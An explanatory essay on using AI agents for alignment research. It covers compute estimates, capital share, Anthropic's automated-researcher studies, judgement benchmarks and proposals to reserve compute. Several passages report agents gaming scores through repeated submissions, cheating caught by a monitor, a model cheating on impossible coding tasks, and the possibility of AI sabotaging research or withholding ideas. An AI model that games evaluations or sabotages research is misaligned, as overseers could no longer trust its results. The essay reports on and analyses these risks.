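Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers a lab's inference compute could replace. OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. So

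10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or 20 million researcher-equivalents. They allow for an error of ten times in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

The estimate holds only if AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs. The token count measures how much text a model writes in a day, not whether that text is as useful as a day of an expert's work. The calculation also uses all of OpenAI's inference compute, most of which the company needs to serve its customers. One percent of that compute would still provide 200,000 researcher-equivalents, far more than the whole field of AI safety employs.

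The compute available for experiments is a tighter limit. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's total capacity at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. If 20 million AI researchers shared that capacity, each would get two chip-hours a day, even if running the researchers took no chips. An Anthropic fellow's budget is enough to rent about 168 chip-hours a day.

Tasks that only humans can do are another limit. If a lab with 5,000 people added 20 million AI researchers who could do only half the tasks, its output would be less than six times the original level, according to Tadepalli's formula. Chan and colleagues list both limits among the frictions that could slow AI research, along with duplicated effort, ideas that get harder to find, shortages of training data, and processes that take time regardless of how many researchers there are. For example, a training run can last three months or more,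 and adding researchers doesn't make its final results available sooner.

### Capital share as a measure

As agents take over research, a lab should spend more of its research budget on compute and less on people. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, therefore propose tracking the capital share:

capital share = research compute costs / total research spending × 100.

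Labs already have the spending figures needed to calculate their capital share. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending implies a capital share of at least 59 percent, even if everything other than compute is counted as research staff.

But the capital share can be high without automation. A safety team that spends $5 million on pay and $1 million on compute has a capital share of 17 percent. If it spends another $4 million on compute, the share rises to 50 percent, whether the extra compute runs agents or larger experiments. Changes in chip prices and waste can also affect the share. Chan and colleagues suggest reading it alongside a breakdown of compute by use, which would show whether inference inside the lab is growing.

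The capital share can fall even as AI agents do more work. In Tadepalli's model with half the tasks automated, raising AI labour from 10 to 1,000 researcher-equivalents per person cuts AI labour's share of the value of research from 19 percent to 1 percent, because AI labour becomes so abundant that another unit is worth very little. A lab that adjusted its spending to match would show a falling capital share.

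### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The best evidence that compute can already do safety research comes from two Anthropic studies. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave AI agents a small version of the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and the agents have to use those labels to train a stronger model. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

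Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Each agent ran its own experiments and shared findings and code with the others. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000 for tokens and model training, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents cost about as much as the two human researchers and got a much better result, although the agents' hourly rate makes them look cheaper. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its later study, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800.

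The 0.97 needs some discounting because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some exploited this by keeping lucky runs or changing one answer at a time to find the correct label. Because of this, Wen and colleagues also tried two of the methods on new datasets. The best one worked for both mathematics and coding, while the other worked only for mathematics. They then tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but they have not yet shown that it works at full scale.

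### Ten failures in small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a combined score from three to five benchmarks. The rules disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and agents couldn't use a stronger model to write the training data.

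For all ten failures, the top-scoring method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In open-ended audits, where another AI system tries to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns, they helped in almost every case.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use.

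A second comparison is better evidence on whether people and agents are complements. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so the marginal product of a human suggestion was close to zero on these problems. But in the April study, giving each agent a different direction helped a great deal, because agents without one soon converged on a few approaches. The August agents ran on a newer model and began with a shared survey of the literature, and either difference might explain the change.

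People still did a lot before the agents started, choosing the failures and selecting and checking the benchmarks. Their choice of several different benchmarks was essential to the result, because when agents worked towards only one, their improvements didn't generalise.

The work also needed very little experimental compute. Training all 1,601 methods in the study, at half an hour each, would take about 800 chip-hours, or five days of one Anthropic fellow's compute budget. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, which would make each experiment much longer. Chips for experiments could then become scarce even if there were plenty of AI researchers.

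In a trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, it closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 needed just over 2,000 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score, and Anthropic's normal training has to deal with far more than these ten failures.

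### Choosing between ideas

Both studies gave agents a score to improve. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement without such a score, by asking models to pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model was clearly worse than humans and perhaps no better than guessing, which would give 50 percent.

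Newer models haven't improved on this. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two of them scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a different part of judgement, and AI did much better. Models and human experts were given eight AI research problems, including one on making models resist adversarial prompts. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

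Spending more inference compute on thinking seems to improve the choice of experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 did better with each increase in effort across four levels. At the highest level, which kept it thinking while experiments ran, it used experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently as at the level below and cost 53 percent more. The interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so this last gain may not be real.

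If the effect is real, compute spent on thinking can partly replace compute spent on experiments, but whether this saves money depends on the size of the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn's figures imply that the extra thinking cost roughly $140 per attempt and saved about 11 chip-hours, worth less than $30. If each experiment had needed a hundred chips, saving the same amount of time would have been worth nearly $3,000. Paying for more thinking before each run therefore makes most sense for large training experiments.

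*TASTE* and *TasteVal* don't contradict each other. In *TasteVal*, models received a problem, a score and quick feedback, and could correct a bad guess by running another experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. In *TASTE*, models had to judge a proposal before anyone had tried it. A model with better judgement than *TASTE*'s experts would lose points for disagreeing with them.

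Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented component in the 540 model submissions they classified or in the human experts' submissions, so this finding is poor evidence that people are more original than models.

### The work left for people

Deciding what to measure looks like the scarcest human contribution. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Agents can try hundreds of solutions to a safety problem for a few thousand dollars, but only after someone has turned the problem into a reliable set of tests. A person who notices a new kind of failure and builds a good test for it could put far more compute to use than one who suggests another fix for a known failure.

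Checking results is the next constraint. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. A monitor could find these because the rules were clear, but many alignment questions have no agreed test of a right answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, 2026) argues that agents could produce convincing work on such questions with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A lab might then be confident in a model that it had failed to align.

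Careful checking is also expensive compared with the research itself. At the studies' rates, an hour of a researcher's time costs as much as seven agent-hours in the April study. Spending one hour on each of the 1,601 methods would take a person about 40 working weeks. People can concentrate on the few best methods, and Wen and colleagues found it much quicker to verify the agents' ideas than to come up with them. Verification may not stay quicker if agents start producing ideas that people struggle to understand.

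Choosing which problems to work on probably belongs on the list too, though the evidence is thinner. TasteVal doesn't test it, and *TASTE* covers only choices between existing proposals. The August study suggests that people add little by choosing the method once the problem and the tests are fixed.

These tasks call for experienced researchers, whom MATS Research had already identified as the field's main shortage. Many junior researchers learn by implementing and tuning methods, which is what agents do best. Chan and colleagues warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that people who do less hands-on research could lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors. A safety team that replaces its junior staff with agents could save money for a few years but end up with nobody able to check the agents' work.

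## Reserving compute for automated alignment research

AI agents can already do some alignment research for a few thousand dollars, so labs don't need large blocks of chips to use them today. Labs would need them if agents learned to do most of the work. Some researchers therefore want labs to commit in advance to giving a large share of their compute, perhaps a quarter, to automated alignment research once AI systems can do it well.

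Because chip-hours can't be stored, the reserve is a claim on future compute. Until the AI systems are ready to do alignment research, the chips serve customers or run other research. The lab has to keep the right to take them back, so it can't promise that capacity to customers under long contracts.

### Where the idea comes from

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) paired the company's pledge of compute with a plan to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. In AXRP's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike explained that OpenAI would ask this system to figure out how to align superintelligence. The company also planned to deliberately train misaligned models to confirm that its methods could detect them.

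This plan suggests a reason to save most of the promised compute for the fourth year, since a lab can't run an automated researcher until it has built one. But by then, an amount fixed in July 2023 could be a tiny part of OpenAI's total compute.

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AI speeds up capability research and one in which it speeds up safety work. He expects safety to fall behind if only capability research gets the extra labour. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he focuses on AI that can do every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He warns that even a lab with such a system could fail by giving it too little compute, staff or time, but he doesn't estimate how much compute would be enough.

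*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of progress into years or months. That would leave a lab little time to negotiate over chips, which is another reason to reserve them early. The paper also calls for preparing for a wider range of challenges than alignment, and a reserve restricted to alignment research wouldn't help with the others.

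### The argument in steps

1. AI will be able to do useful alignment research before it is able to take control from people.
2. Once it can, the amount of compute will limit how much of this research gets done.
3. Without an earlier commitment, the lab will give the research too little compute, because capability research and customers will be competing for the same chips.
4. The lab should therefore commit the compute in advance.

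The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that more alignment research by AI lowers the risk overall, even if some of it makes AI more capable.

### Whether AI can help before it is dangerous

Carlsmith uses "sweet spot" for the period when AI can help greatly with safety but can't yet disempower humanity. Critics doubt that this period exists, because they think a model too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to solve alignment, and a stronger one can't be trusted to do it. Carlsmith reports that the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, thought in early 2024 that people would first have to enhance human intelligence.

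Carlsmith's main reply is that alignment research includes many kinds of work. Some is ordinary experimental science, where results can be tested. Some is conceptual, such as deciding whether a test on today's models is evidence about a far more capable one, and people have to judge that work mostly by argument. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest.

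In recent studies, agents have beaten human researchers on several well-defined alignment problems, which supports the part of this reply about experiments. The studies don't show that a safe model could solve the conceptual problems. The sweet spot could also be too short to use, though a lab can lengthen it by slowing development or restricting what its models can do.

### Which research speeds up first

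Capability research might speed up so much earlier than safety research that AI becomes dangerous before it can help with alignment. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to forecast which will speed up first by scoring five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors. The averages below come from its scores, and a higher number means AI should speed up the work more easily.

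| Factor | Weight | Safety research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on results | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Progress limited by labour, not compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| More engineering than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
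| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

The scores average one person's judgements with those of three chatbots, so the ranking is only a rough guess. If safety research had feedback as clear as capability research does, the gap would shrink from 1.24 points to about 0.06. Better tests for alignment could therefore change the ranking, and people can start building them now.

A commenter on the forecast gives another reason to expect a smaller gap. Capability researchers will eventually want models that can handle tasks lasting months, and measuring progress on such tasks directly takes a long time. Many alignment experiments would still produce results within minutes or hours.

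If capability research speeds up before alignment research does, a lab that waits to reserve compute until AI is good at alignment research could start too late. A lab that expects this has more reason to limit capability research directly.

### Whether chips or checking would limit the work

The forecast rates safety research as less limited by compute than capability research, which weakens the case for a large reserve. How much compute agents could use depends mainly on the size of their experiments. A tenth of OpenAI's estimated capacity, or about 170,000 H100s, provides 4.1 million chip-hours a day. If half of that went to half-hour training runs on single chips, like those in Anthropic's August study, agents could test about 4 million methods a day. If people spent an hour on one method in every thousand, the work would occupy about 500 of them full time.

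If each experiment took 10,000 chip-hours instead, the same chips could run only about 200 a day. Compute would then be scarce, and 500 people could check every result. The case for a large reserve therefore depends on alignment research needing large experiments.

Checking is also hard in ways that more staff wouldn't fix. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes how a lab would have to combine many results into one estimate of whether its next model is safe. If ten independent tests each miss a dangerous model one time in five, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the tests share a flaw that makes all of them fail, the chance that all ten miss it is about 5 percent, and adding more tests with the same flaw won't reduce it. Copies of one AI system are especially likely to share flaws because they have the same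 weights and training.

Training can make this worse, because developers who reward an AI system for research that human reviewers approve of also reward any mistakes the reviewers miss. Current models already cheat in ways people can catch. In one test with impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time. An AI system secretly working against its developers could also sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas.

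Carlsmith replies that AI should first be used for research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, including research on how to check other kinds of research. This is a good reason to reserve some compute, but it gives little support for releasing all of it on a fixed date. A lab could release more as it gets better at checking research, and use part of the reserve to try to replicate important results with differently trained models.

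### Whether a lab needs to promise in advance

As AI takes over more of the work of research, each extra chip adds more to a team's output. Alignment research may therefore start to need a lot of compute just when chips become most valuable for capability research. Managers who would give alignment researchers a quarter of the lab's chips today might refuse once those chips could put the lab ahead of its rivals.

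A sceptic could answer that a promise makes no difference, because a lab that cares enough will release the compute anyway and one that doesn't will break its word. OpenAI's recent history offers some support for both claims. In August 2026 it paused some frontier training over safety concerns, although its compute pledge didn't require it to. After it made a compute promise in 2023, the team at the centre of the plan received far less than its members had expected.

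But a lab's managers and staff disagree with each other, and a public promise strengthens those who want to keep it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* relies on this effect when it calls the company's published goals a "forcing function" for work that needs many departments. The effect has limits. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for part of a security project from 15 May to 30 September to free resources for another security goal. That may have been sensible, but managers could give an equally sensible reason for delaying the release of chips to alignment research. A lab could make such delays harder by giving an outside body or a separate board control over the reserved compute.

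Fear of rivals is harder for a lab to overcome by making a promise alone. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives an example with two countries. Each estimates a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Each country has a reason to rush if the other does, but may prefer to hold back if the other holds back. The same could be true of labs, so a lab could reserve a modest share of its compute whatever its rivals do and promise a larger share if they match it.

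### Alignment work that speeds up capability

Critics also worry that a reserve would advance capabilities. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers contributed greatly to AI progress over the past decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capability research is now mostly meaningless. Automated researchers could repeat this on a larger scale, especially if the lab rewards them for making models more reliable.

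A reserve's effect on capabilities depends on where its chips come from as well as how the agents use them. Gan uses a spillover rate of one-fifth, meaning that a chip used for alignment research adds one-fifth as much to capabilities as a chip used for capability research. At that rate, and ignoring diminishing returns, moving a chip from capability research to alignment removes 80 percent of what it was adding to capabilities. Moving a chip from serving customers to alignment speeds capabilities up by 20 percent of what a capability-research chip would add. A lab that worries about spillover should therefore take the reserve's chips from capability research.

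### Spending early or waiting

Waiting gives a lab better AI researchers and more compute. If a lab's compute doubles every six months, four-fifths of the chip-hours it has over two years come in the second year. Carlsmith warns that people could waste time automating work that would be much easier with a slightly better model. He also suggests that if a lab can slow down only for a limited time, it may do best to wait until AI can use that time to improve safety.

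The disadvantage of waiting is that safety research can't reduce danger that people have already faced. In Gan's model, each unit of safety knowledge cuts all later danger by the same proportion, so the value of more knowledge depends on how much danger is still ahead. In his baseline, three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of capability development, so knowledge that arrives at the halfway point can reduce only that portion. Considering this effect alone, waiting until then is worthwhile only if safety research has become at least a third more productive per unit of compute.

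The threshold rises when the compute comes from customers, because a fixed share of compute does more for them as the lab's chips multiply and its models improve. Gan finds that safety compute should grow relative to customers' compute only when

g > h/A + c,

where g is the monthly growth rate of safety productivity, h is the current monthly hazard, A is the hazard still ahead, and c is the monthly growth in the value that customers get from a fixed share. In his calibration, c is at least 5.5 percent. If safety productivity doesn't grow at all, the best ratio of safety compute to customers' compute falls by more than 10 percent a month.

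In Gan's main case, early spending cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the danger at full speed is lower, early spending cuts the chance from 25 to 14 percent.

Several assumptions favour this early schedule:

- **Services.** Gan gives a unit of customer services the same weight at every date. He notes that models by Jones and Aschenbrenner, in which extra consumption matters less as people get richer, can favour moving resources towards safety over time.
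- **Compute.** Safety learning depends on the share of compute that safety receives. If the part that uses compute grows with the square root of the amount instead, growth in the lab's compute no longer favours early spending.
- **Lasting knowledge.** What researchers learn from weaker models keeps its full value for stronger ones. Early spending is worth less if those lessons go out of date.
- **The end of the danger.** The hazard stops when capability development finishes. If some continues, safety's share should fall more slowly, but it should still fall relative to customers' share.

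Automation mostly affects safety productivity, which must rise more than 3.2-fold over Gan's 18 months for later spending to be better. A rise that large is possible, since automating half the tasks can raise output more than fourfold in Tadepalli's model of AI research. If safety research gained that much within the 18 months, waiting could be better for part of that time, though this would also depend on how quickly the danger was passing.

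Gan's result only partly conflicts with a reserve, because his 18 months begin when AI can already do all of a lab's coding, and a reserve that started then would count as early spending. His result is an argument against waiting until AI is close to outperforming top experts at everything. Before the coding milestone, the most useful preparation is probably work that takes more staff time than compute, such as writing research proposals, building alignment tests and setting up software that future agents can use.

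### Triggers, standing shares and caps

A trigger releases the reserved compute when AI reaches a set level of ability, while a standing share provides some compute from the start. A cap on capability research frees chips that the lab can use for alignment. The table compares these three policies at a lab whose compute doubles every six months, assuming that AI can do most alignment research after one year. In the table, 100 units is the work that the lab's starting compute could do in a year.

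| Design | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Standing share of 5% | 11 | 43 |
| 2%, rising to 25% when AI is ready | 4 | 216 |
| The same trigger, six months late | 4 | 150 |
| The same trigger, if it never takes effect | 4 | 17 |
| Cap that leaves 11% for research outside the capability category | 24 | 95 |

The trigger provides far more compute once AI is ready, but if it fails, the lab's alignment researchers get less than half as much in the second year as they would from the standing share. Its value therefore depends on how readiness is measured. ptd's target of 25 percent by 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index has the advantage that outsiders can calculate a model's score. But the index measures general ability, so a model could score well and still judge safety research badly. A set of unpublished alignment problems would better test whether agents can use the compute,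 although the lab could underinvest in this skill to avoid setting off the trigger. Any trigger should also cover unreleased models, because a lab may never release its best automated researchers.

Using two triggers could reduce the risk of a bad measurement. General capability could trigger the release of enough compute to test whether AI can do alignment research, and good results on those tests could trigger the release of the rest. A standing share of compute would let a human team keep working in the meantime.

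A cap frees compute immediately, but it doesn't automatically direct that compute to alignment. In Dean and Larsen's example, the cap frees 46 percentage points of a lab's compute, but customers get 32 of them and research outside the capability category gets only 7. If the lab gave this research 23 points instead, the research would rise from 4 to 27 percent of the lab's compute, and customers would still gain 16 points.

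A cap also slows the development of the AI systems that would do the alignment research, so they might not be ready after a year. Human researchers could use the delay to prepare. Dean and Larsen think the year gained from their cap most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to introduce more lasting rules.

Labs could also give alignment researchers a head start with each new model. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* suggests using a new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. The AI Futures Project has proposed a longer delay as one of several options for regulators. Under this rule, companies couldn't use a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. Exempting alignment research would give it a nine-month lead but would also let a new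 and possibly misaligned model influence how the lab aligns its successor. A lab could limit the exemption to work that people can check.

### What labs have committed to

As of early December 2026, no frontier lab appears to have publicly committed to reserving a share of its future compute for automated alignment research. OpenAI's 2023 pledge comes closest, but it specified no condition that would trigger the reservation.

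In *Advancing independent research AI alignment*, OpenAI also announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers created by the UK's AI Security Institute. The grant can pay for people as well as compute. If the fund spent all of it on renting chips at $3 an hour, it would get 2.5 million chip-hours, about as many as OpenAI's estimated total capacity provides in an hour and a half.

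Anthropic has estimated how much of its research compute goes to safety, but has not promised a minimum. The goals in its roadmap as of May 2026 include checking its training data and assessing Claude's behaviour, but do not specify a share of compute for alignment research. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies joined in September does not set an amount either.

According to the AI Futures Project, over 1,000 people at frontier AI companies signed a letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, though the letter doesn't bind their employers.

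Labs may have to decide soon. Anthropic considers it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields including AI.
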